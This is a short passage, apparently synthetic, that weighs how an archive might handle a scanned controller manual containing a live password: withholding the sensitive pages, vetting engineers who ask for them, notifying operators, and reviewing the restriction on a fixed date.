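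In that case the archive could withhold the few sensitive pages and publish the rest. Historians would still learn how the machine worked, and most repairs would not need the missing pages. Engineers who did need them could get them by showing that they work with a plant that uses the controller. The archive could also contact the operators it can identify, who may not know that the password is in print. Excluding AI crawlers would not be enough, because an agent could fetch the scan through an ordinary browser. A limit on bulk downloads would not help either, because the sensitive material is in a single document.

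The archive would have to review the decision on a fixed date. If a second copy had appeared on a public website by then, q would have fallen and the restriction would be inconveniencing engineers with little benefit. If the last plant using the controller had replaced it, the archive could publish the whole manual.
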